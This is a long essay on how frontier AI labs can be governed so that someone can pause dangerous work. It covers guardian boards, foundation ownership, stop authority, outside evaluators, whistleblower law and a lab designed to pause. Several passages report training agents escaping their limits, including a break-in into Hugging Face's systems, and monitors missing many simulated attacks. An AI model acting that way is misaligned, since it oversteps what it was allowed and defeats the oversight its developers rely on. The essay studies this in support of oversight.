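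In 2021 that board said it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever objected. It faced boycotts and lawsuits, and several American states' pension funds sold its shares. The next year, against the board's wishes, it gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream there. It later split off its whole ice cream business. Gioino reports that Unilever lost $20 billion or more in market value in the months after the board's decision, though investors had other reasons to sell, including Unilever's unpopular attempt to buy a large consumer health business.

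Fried draws the same lesson from OpenAI, where directors who distrusted Altman lost their board seats while he stayed, and many safety researchers later left. On this view, guardians who go too far harm their own cause as well as the investors. Gioino adds that when Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to start their own companies, neither adopted a guardian structure.

Three companies are too few to establish a rule, and the outcomes depended heavily on how the guardians acted. Ben & Jerry's board took on a dispute that angered people on every side, and OpenAI's board gave its staff almost no explanation. Neither board had prepared the people who would have to carry out its decision. Fried's argument better supports the conclusion that guardians need allies than the conclusion that they always fail.

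### Companies that foundations own

Denmark has much more experience with owners who put a purpose above their own profit. Foundations control several of its largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. A founder typically gives the foundation enough shares to control the company. The foundation has no owners, and its board must follow the founder's charter, which often requires it to keep the company going and give surplus money to science or charity.

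Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied these companies for decades. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), he, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn compared them with other Danish firms. Foundation-owned companies kept the same owner for longer, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. According to a figure often quoted from this research, about 60% of them survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. In an earlier study of companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies did no worse financially than the others.

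Low debt helps a lab that may need to pause, because the lab can survive a bad year without asking lenders for help. A foundation also can't easily sell its shares, so it has a reason to avoid gambles that might destroy the company. But wanting the company to survive is different from wanting to keep the public safe. A foundation that avoids risky loans might still approve a risky model if it thought falling behind was the greater danger to the company.

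The survival figures probably overstate the effect of foundation ownership. Founders are more likely to give a company to a foundation if it is already successful, and many charters forbid a sale, so these companies are less likely to disappear in a takeover. A Danish public authority also supervises the foundations. Most of these companies grew slowly out of their own profits, while frontier labs have raised more than $100 billion each or have a giant parent company. A lab with Anthropic's computing commitments would find it hard to be as cautious about debt as a Danish foundation.

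Henry Hansmann and Thomsen compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies using data from 2003 to 2008. Companies tended to perform better financially when there was more distance between the foundation and the company's managers, for instance through separate boards. This suggests that a foundation can supervise a company well without its directors also running it, which is a point against OpenAI's overlapping boards. The result does not show that distance helps a foundation protect a mission, because the study measured only financial performance.

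A foundation can win a fight with its company's board, as Novo Nordisk's did in October 2025. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which had about 77% of the company's votes, wanted to replace directors faster than the board would accept. The chairman and six other directors stepped down, and the foundation's own chairman took over. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, the company's scientists did not threaten to leave. But the foundation wanted the company to compete harder in the American market for weight-loss drugs, and staff and investors have less reason to revolt against that than against an owner who wants to stop making the next product.

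### Could such a body order a pause?

These structures have the best chance of working when management already wants to pause. Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It also disclosed that it had chosen not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, so that it could use the computing for research and safety. Despite these warnings, investors bought the shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had originally hoped for, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. This suggests that investors will finance a lab whose leaders can put something ahead of profit, though the buyers may have assumed that Anthropic would seldom do so.

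Such a board can also protect a chief executive who wants to pause. If a large shareholder complains, the chief executive can truthfully answer that the directors would not approve a restart and that the shareholder cannot replace them. At a company where shareholders elect every director, the same complaint might start a campaign to remove the chief executive.

The case against relying on these bodies is that they may not stop a management that wants to continue. The trustees would first need to know that something was wrong, and most of their information comes from the company. They would need people who could examine a disputed test result without reporting to the executives whose plans depended on it. They would also need the will to provoke a crisis at a company worth more than a trillion dollars, on evidence that might turn out to be wrong. There is no public record of Anthropic's trustees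 forcing its executives to change a decision. The trustees may have agreed with every important decision, changed some in private, or let a few pass that they disliked.

A LexBlog commentary argues that leaders' convictions matter more than a company's structure. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense made demands of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, which had the more elaborate arrangements for protecting its mission, did not visibly resist, while Anthropic did, at great commercial risk. This is one comparison of companies that differed in many ways, and it concerned the use of models, not a pause. Still, the argument is consistent with the halts of 2026. Executives announced most of them, and no outside director or trustee has publicly taken credit for any.

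If conviction matters this much, the trust may have the most influence when it chooses a director, long before any emergency. Replacing a director during a crisis takes time and looks like an attack on the company. The trustees could instead ask each candidate what test result would make them vote to stop, and whether they would still vote that way if half the research staff threatened to resign. They could write down the answers and bring them to the meeting where the director has to decide.

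## Who may stop the work, and who is protected for objecting

A director can vote only on a danger that someone has noticed and reported to the board. Stopping dangerous work takes three powers: seeing the problem, objecting to the decision, and halting the work. The power to halt the work is called *stop authority*, and someone who can only recommend a halt does not have it.

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot, and the company was slow to stop the run even though it detected the problem quickly. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours, partly because staff were confused about whether to stop it. A clear rule on when to stop might have saved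 two hours, far more than the few minutes that better monitoring could have saved.

### The argument of *Who Can Say No?*

Rosenbacke and colleagues think a lab is under control only if identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the work in time to change the outcome, and are held accountable if they fail to act. They want every lab to say publicly who inside it can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check.

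An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A lab that has never done either should admit it. The paper proposes three measures:

- **A record of each important decision, written beforehand.** It lists who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the work going ahead. The public summary leaves out the challenger's name, but it does name anyone who overrode a warning.
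- **A supervisor inside the lab.** All participating labs pay into a common fund, so no lab pays its own supervisor. Concerns go to a senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. A person who does not report to the chief executive can halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting agents work outside a sandbox.
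- **Two published times.** One is how long the lab took to build a model, and the other is how long an independent team took to check it.

Suppose a lab finishes a model every 90 days, and its only review team needs 120 days to review each one. The team finishes reviewing the first model on day 210 and the second on day 330. When the lab completes its fourth model on day 360, only two have been reviewed. The paper calls this backlog review debt. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but each new model would still arrive before the previous one had been fully reviewed. The paper therefore recommends that labs state in advance which checks they must finish before the next step.

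For now, the paper proposes only that labs publish their arrangements, which any lab can do alone. Binding stops would come later, through a contract that takes effect once enough labs have signed. A lab facing an expensive stop could still withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad, so the paper predicts that lasting oversight will need legislation. It lists fifty precedents, from football referees to the tribunes of ancient Rome, as illustrations and does not claim that they would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may gain if labs adopt the proposals.

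### What made stops work elsewhere

On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, so most pulls disrupt production very little. Steve Schifferes reported for the BBC in 2007 that workers at Toyota's plant in Kentucky pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled theirs twice a week. Fewer faults at Ford surely cannot explain a gap that large. Schifferes blamed long-standing mistrust between Ford's workers and managers, which installing a cord does not remove.

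Drug trials are a closer comparison with AI than a car assembly line, where a fault in a door is easy to see and a stop loses only minutes. In a drug trial, the evidence is uncertain and a halt can destroy a product. In many large trials, an independent committee looks at the results at set times, while the company and the doctors don't know which treatment is doing better. The committee compares the results with limits written down before the trial and advises the company whether to continue.

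In 1989 such a committee was monitoring a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats. It found 56 deaths among 730 patients taking either encainide or flecainide, and 22 among 725 taking a placebo. Doctors had prescribed both drugs widely because they made heartbeats more regular. The investigators stopped giving them to patients in the trial. In December 2006 another committee told Pfizer that 82 patients taking its cholesterol drug torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the control group. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug, and its chief executive had praised it to investors days earlier. Pfizer ended the whole programme at once, and its shares fell by about 10%.

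Neither committee could order a halt. But a company that ignored advice to stop would have had to explain further deaths to regulators, courts and doctors, so the advice had almost the force of a veto. Advice to an AI lab would have similar force only if the advisers could publish it and the lab would suffer for ignoring it.

It also matters whether the people who can stop the work have a financial stake in it. During a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx, the safety monitoring committee saw that more patients were dying or having serious heart problems on Vioxx than on the comparison drug, and it let the trial continue. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because of its heart risks. NPR later reported that the committee's chairman and his wife had owned about $73,000 of Merck shares. The committee had a scientific explanation for the difference, and nobody can show that the shares changed the chairman's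 judgement, but he would have been easier to trust without them.

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA create a separate technical authority with the sole power to waive technical requirements. Shuttle managers could then no longer waive those requirements for their own programme. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

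NASA adopted a version of this. In June 2006 its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against the next shuttle launch because foam might again break off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and publicly defended the decision. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle landed safely, though that does not prove Griffin was right. But unlike the Challenger engineers' warning, this objection reached the person in charge, and everyone knew who had decided to fly.

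There is statistical evidence from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at more than 70 large American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with experience in finance.

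Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower *tail risk*, measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Cautious banks may simply have been more willing to give risk officers status, and the study's statistical controls can't fully rule this out.

The index measures how much a risk officer earns, while *Who Can Say No?* is about what the pay depends on. A lab could satisfy both by paying its risk officer in cash, and nearly as much as the chief executive. It would also have to protect the officer's job. Lehman Brothers moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, to a government relations post in 2007, the year before the bank collapsed.

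### What the labs have now

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of its foundation, has had the power to halt a release since September 2024, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

In November 2026, OpenAI described its safety reviews between research, internal use and release, and was vaguer about the committee's role. It wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. This wording does not guarantee that either body sees a decision before staff act on it, or establish that the committee can stop a training run.

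OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can object to work but cannot stop it, because the company's leadership may reject its recommendations. In 2025 the group's chair was an OpenAI employee and its leaders served one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Changing leaders regularly brings in new people, but a chair may soon be working again for the executives whose plans they questioned.

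OpenAI has done more to make a single job easy to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which gives each research job an identification number and checks that the number is still valid whenever the job requests output from a model. Once someone cancels the number, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access to model output. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, a researcher or an automated monitor can order the halt, but OpenAI has published no figures on how often this has happened or how many halts were false alarms.

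The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, so Control Room would not have settled the confusion in September over whether to give it. The company's 30-minute rule helps more with that because it makes pausing the default. OpenAI also tested its new monitors on a replay of the July break-in, a known incident and so easier to catch than a new one. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

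Nobody can object to something the monitors have missed, and Anthropic has published a harder test of how much its own monitors miss. It ran 40 simulated attacks past them ten times each. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time, as reported in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with its safety policy. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks each year whether the company followed its main procedures, according to Williams and Freund. thezvi reads the current policy as giving senior executives, the board and the trust a veto over big advances in capability, but points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Kaplan, one of its founders. Kaplan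 has the seniority that Ellul and Yerramilli's index rewards and understands the models better than almost anyone. But a founder with billions of dollars in shares, even one who has pledged most of them to charity, is far from the disinterested objector in *Who Can Say No?*.

### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 both Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

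The access is narrower than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

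Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. These rules are reasonable protections for trade secrets, but they also make it hard for a worried employee to get a warning out through Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

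METR had less access to Anthropic when it reviewed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, under an agreement made before Amodei's promise. Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or blocked it, but it removed nothing.

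Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They did not think Anthropic's report came close to ruling out misalignment. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version. Readers did not learn what the examples were, only that they had made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

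METR worked under better terms for its November review of automated research. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR had a right to disclose the removal and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of what might slow further acceleration. That analysis would have helped outsiders judge how urgently the labs need to slow down.

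| Who | What they can see | Can they object? | Can they stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's researchers and monitors | Individual research jobs | Yes | Yes, one job at a time |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Cases that reach it | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Mostly what the company reports | Yes | Releases, but no stated power over training |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Nearly everything | Yes | Apparently, under a policy the company can change |
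| Anthropic's staff | Their own work and internal risk reports | Yes, anonymously | No |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Selected models, data and staff | Yes, in published reports | No |
| METR at Anthropic | What Anthropic shares | Yes, subject to redaction | No |

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators need insiders who will talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

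The researchers gave their account on 8 October. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him in person that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. He had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

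OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, as well as "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It would not give details, because it usually keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and privacy can prevent it from defending itself. But thezvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, an earlier OpenAI researcher, also says the company dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. The post also quotes a message Korbak wrote before his dismissal, saying he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very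 happy to be allowed to say so.

The dismissals could silence other staff even if OpenAI's account is true. Employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell how to avoid doing the same, so their safest choice is to say nothing to outsiders. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, and a month later it signed the agreements with outside assessors. The approved lists give staff a clearer rule, though a restrictive one. OpenAI could also let an independent lawyer read the investigation and publish a one-page conclusion on whether safety concerns played any part in the dismissals. This would protect its secrets and reassure staff more than another company statement would.

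### What the law protects

California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of an incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

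Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them even without the report.

SB 53 does not include journalists or groups such as METR among those to whom staff may report, so it would probably not protect Korbak's conversations with METR. It might protect the warnings he gave inside the company, if he could show that they concerned a specific and substantial danger. The law does not protect most engineers who train models, because managing risk is not their job. An older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government, but training a dangerous model may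 not break any law.

When Anthropic listed its shares, its staff also gained protection under the federal Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which covers employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Such fraud could include misleading statements about safety in a prospectus. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed wider federal protection for people who report dangers from AI. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act.

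These laws help an employee's warning reach an official who may be able to act, but none of them lets the employee stop the work. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has tested that claim yet. Such a lawsuit can lead to penalties or a court order, but usually long after the training run is over.

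### Would a veto make labs too cautious?

People with a veto tend to get blamed for accidents they allowed and get little credit for useful work they let through, so they may stop too much. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. The problem grows with the number of people who have a veto. Suppose ten people can each halt a run, and each wrongly sees danger in 5% of safe runs. If they judge independently, together they will halt about 40% of the safe runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A lab with 20 safe runs a year would stop about eight of them.

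If only one person has a veto, a dangerous run is more likely to go ahead. Suppose each of the ten has a 30% chance of recognising a dangerous run. One person alone would miss it 70% of the time, while the chance that at least one of the ten objects is about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰) if they judge independently. In practice, colleagues see the same evidence and share the same assumptions, so ten vetoes add less protection and cause fewer false alarms than they would with independent judgments.

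A time limit on each halt makes it practical to let many people stop the work. If each of the eight mistaken halts lasted three months, the lab could hardly function. If each lasted three days unless a second body extended it, they would add 24 days of delay, spread over eight runs. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar, a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal. Toyota's cord works on the same principle, with stops measured in minutes.

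Managers could wait for a three-day stop to end, so work should restart only after a named person has answered the objection in writing. Some problems also take longer than three days to understand, as OpenAI's engineers found with the traffic they noticed in May, so the second body would have to be willing to extend a stop while the evidence was still unclear. Nobody can take back a model's weights once a lab has published them, so an objection to publishing them should block the release until the review is finished.

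Time limits do not prevent capture, in which the people with the veto come to share the interests of the company they are supposed to check. The Swiss bank supervisor FINMA had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. American regulators let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that supervisors serve fixed terms, wait before taking a job at the lab, and record their decisions not to act as well as their decisions to stop work.

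A lab can test its stop authority before an emergency. It could ask a junior engineer to halt an important run, without warning the managers, while an outside evaluator watches. The evaluator would time the halt, note who tried to reverse it, and check a year later whether the engineer's pay or promotion had suffered.

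## A lab planned from the start to pause

Staff would find it easier to practise stopping in a company that expected to stop one day. Eli Tyre describes such a company in *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*. From the first day, its leaders would tell staff, investors and the public that they planned to pause.

### Why build another lab?

Tyre largely accepts the argument that a superintelligent AI would probably be dangerous, because systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power and resist shutdown. But Tyre doesn't think this argument alone is enough evidence to justify something as unusual as a treaty halting frontier development. Governments would need to know more about how AI systems behave and why, and some of that knowledge can come only from experiments in training them.

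Tyre's deliberately trivial example is that almost all the leading models, asked to name their favourite animal in one word, answer "octopus" almost every time. To find out why, researchers would look for the stage of training at which the habit appears, then return to a saved copy of the model from just before that stage and repeat the rest of the training in many different ways. Tyre wants the same done for lying and resisting shutdown, until researchers can predict from a model's training how it will behave in unfamiliar situations.

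This work requires copies of the model saved at every stage of training and enough money to repeat expensive runs, so Tyre can see the case for a company that sells AI products and spends much of the profit on studying its own models. That is close to Anthropic's stated plan, though Tyre endorses the idea and not the company.

In 2026, accidents probably did more than experiments to persuade people that AI was moving too fast. A footnote in Tyre had suggested that AI might frighten enough people to produce a slowdown without better science. But a government would still need better science to know when a pause can safely end.

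### What Tyre asks for

Tyre's lab would have to meet eight conditions:

1. Its executives say in most interviews, and almost every time they testify to a government, that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. If that is still true when superintelligence is near, they say, every company must stop frontier development, though not applications, and the lab will ask the government for a global pause. It also tries to get rival labs to say the same.
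2. Someone tells each new employee that the lab plans to pause and that their shares may then lose much of their value. Staff regularly discuss when to stop.
3. A board or similar body, and not the executives, decides when to pause. Its members own no shares, understand how AI might cause a catastrophe, and can judge the technical evidence themselves.
4. The lab regularly publishes its leaders' current thinking on how to recognise dangerous capabilities, with a margin of error, and says plainly that these statements are not binding.
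5. It has a reputation for honesty and for keeping its commitments, though it may have trade secrets.
6. It has a good record of releasing models safely and of admitting and correcting its mistakes.
7. Its security is good enough to prevent other companies and countries from stealing its research or its models' weights.
8. Its leaders have consistently shown good judgement.

Tyre added the conditions on security and judgement later. Karnofsky felt that staff at Anthropic were under pressure to find that a model had stayed below a fixed line. Staff at this lab would be under less of that pressure, because its statements on danger levels are not binding. But outsiders also could not accuse the lab of breaking them, so nearly everything would depend on the board.

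Tyre does not ask the lab to promise that it would stop immediately if every other leading developer did, because further scaling might still have scientific and humanitarian value. Demis Hassabis went further in a January 2026 interview, quoted by Shapira in *Special Report*, in which he was willing to advocate a pause if every other company and country would pause too.

For Tyre, the list is the minimum that would make it morally acceptable to run such a lab, and coming close is not enough. Tyre thought that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were the only existing labs that plausibly met any of the conditions, and that they met just one, a good record of releasing models.

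Amodei has since moved closer to the public message Tyre wants by calling for slower AI development and a global agreement. But he also called a pause infeasible and undesirable, whereas Tyre's executives would present one as their default plan. Some critics think the rules Amodei wants would also protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. A lab that campaigned for a pause would face the same suspicion, and could partly answer it by asking for limits that restricted the largest developers first.

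### What the lab should do with a pause

One commenter on Tyre's essay thought the list left out an important question, whether the lab would use a pause well. The commenter wanted the lab to devote more than half its computing power to safety during a pause and to move more than half its capabilities researchers to useful safety projects. The commenter did not want researchers to keep improving algorithms while the lab technically trained no frontier model, or to leave for capabilities work at a start-up.

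The commenter also wanted the lab to prepare as it approached its own criteria for pausing, by raising safety's share of computing above 10% and planning for the pause every day. Going from 2% to 50% overnight would give the safety teams 25 times as much computing, and they would probably waste much of it. Starting from 10%, the increase would be only fivefold. Visible preparations would also make the lab's promise to pause more believable.

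A government that ordered the pause would know much less about the technology than the companies. The commenter expected companies to mislead it, either to end the pause early or to gain an advantage, so a good lab would help officials decide what to measure.

Tyre liked these suggestions but did not make them conditions. The people in the lab would know far more than outsiders, and a choice that looked obvious from outside might be wrong, which is a fair reason not to dictate research projects. The share of computing still seems worth requiring, because an evaluator could check it years before any pause.

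### Can one lab do both jobs?

The most serious objection to Tyre's plan is that a single lab would have to help bring about a pause and then switch smoothly to safety research. To help bring about a pause, the lab probably needs to be at the frontier, where governments and rivals have to take it seriously. By then it will also have acquired the incentives that make it a poor judge of whether scaling can safely resume.

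The objector thought the lab did not need to do the second job, because a pause would give the whole world time to think about what to do with AI. If the pause lasted for years, huge numbers of people would work on making AI safer, partly because they could make money from the results. Most of them would never have worked at a frontier lab.

The commenter who wanted a plan for using the pause expected a more chaotic situation, in which any pause would be fragile and probably wouldn't last for years. It was also unclear how outsiders could get the newest models for safety research without using them for capabilities research. An outside group might spend much of a six-month pause getting the access and equipment it needed.

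The same commenter quantified the worry that safety methods developed on weaker models may fail on stronger ones. Suppose a method has a 25% chance of failing with each new generation of models. If researchers can't test it on the newest ones, the chance that it still works after three generations is 0.75³, or about 42%. The reply, that a pause is for finding methods that don't need to be retested on each generation, also seems right. Together, the two points support letting outside researchers lead the search for lasting methods and giving them access to frontier models for testing.

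One participant was open to a lab whose only job was to prepare to pause and persuade the world to do the same. Once a pause began, the lab would work mainly on maintaining and extending it, and many of its researchers could move to independent institutes. This version is more convincing because the evidence for a restart would not come from people who stood to gain from one. But the lab would have to arrange the handover in advance, with contracts that provided secure access to its models for the institutes and continued pay for the researchers who moved.

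The single-job lab would still have to reach the frontier without losing its willingness to stop. Whether it could do so depends on its investors, staff and rivals.

### Would anyone pay for it or join it?

Investors will fund labs that have no product to sell. According to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, 29 research labs founded over two years raised a total of $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. The best-known is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. It has reportedly raised $8 billion. But SSI's investors are waiting for a superintelligence, and Tyre's lab might refuse to build one.

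Suppose investors think an ordinary new lab has a 10% chance of returning 50 times their money and will otherwise return nothing, for an average return of five times their money. If they think a pause would cut the return to twice their money in half of the successful cases, the average falls to 2.6 times (0.05 × 50 + 0.05 × 2). They might still invest, but the founders would have to sell roughly twice as much of the company to raise the same amount. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a lab planning to pause could still raise money, though on worse terms.

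Many able researchers already want something like this lab. In September 2026, some AI workers were urging top executives to pause until proper safeguards existed, according to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). On the petition's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that labs should start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the US government gets involved.

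But these people have mostly asked their employers to change, which is much easier than joining a new lab and giving up millions of dollars in unvested shares. Anthropic's listing may help, since someone who has already sold shares can afford a lower salary. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon has even pledged to donate his equity. A founder could probably recruit a few hundred good people this way, though perhaps not the thousands that the largest labs employ.

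### Could it keep up without changing?

Money is a bigger problem at the frontier. SSI's $8 billion would cover only about six weeks of the computing bills Anthropic owes for the year to September 2027. SSI says an investment from the chipmaker Nvidia will let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that Sutskever argues AI has moved from an age of scaling to an age of research, in which progress depends on new ideas. If he is right, a small lab could catch up cheaply. But he also said SSI now had research worth scaling up and needed a big Nvidia computer to do it. Even a lab that starts from ideas may therefore end up buying chips as other labs do.

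A lab that falls too far behind loses its influence. The best freely downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by about four months, according to the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier. Customers and governments would have little reason to listen to a lab whose models were worse than ones they could download.

Growth also makes a culture harder to keep. If a lab starts with 100 people and doubles every year, it has 800 after three years, and at most one in eight was there at the beginning. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who thinks organisations dealing with advanced AI end up "bringing it about faster" whatever their original goal.

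SSI's short history gives this some support. It originally said it would release no products until it had built superintelligence, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. By August 2026, when SSI still had only a little over 50 employees, its investors were reportedly pressing for a product, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that it might soon unveil its first model. OpenAI and Anthropic were also founded by people worried about the dangers of AI.

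Employees can also leave and take what they learned to a less cautious organization. In 2025 three people left Epoch AI, a research group that many readers associated with AI safety, and founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. A lab's founder can screen applicants and warn them about the pause, but cannot control what they do after they leave.

### Would it add to the race?

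Tyre accepts that running a scaling lab means "adding fire to the AI capabilities race". The lab would hire researchers, buy chips and give rivals another competitor to worry about before it helped anyone pause. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, an extra team can increase the danger even if it means well.

People argued over a similar question in November 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander criticised what he called SURA, or "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the case against SURA in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. A global pause would be best, the argument goes, but it probably won't happen. The world will then need frontier companies that take alignment seriously, and there will be fewer of them if the worried ones have stopped and their worried staff have quit.

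In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) replied that this plan is in practice the same as openly racing to win. In both cases, people who believe they are the good ones build dangerous technology as fast as they can to have it first. Tyre's lab differs because it would say in advance that it intends to stop, and would give the decision to stop to people without shares. Until it stopped, however, its rivals would see it as another lab trying to beat them.

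Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that people need to prepare for a world without a global pause, but thinks reasonable calls to stop would probably help even then. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a pause that an existing lab could make. The lab would stop frontier training, and perhaps small-scale capabilities research, and move people to alignment and products instead of firing them. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, then work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition. If the others did not follow, it would resume training.

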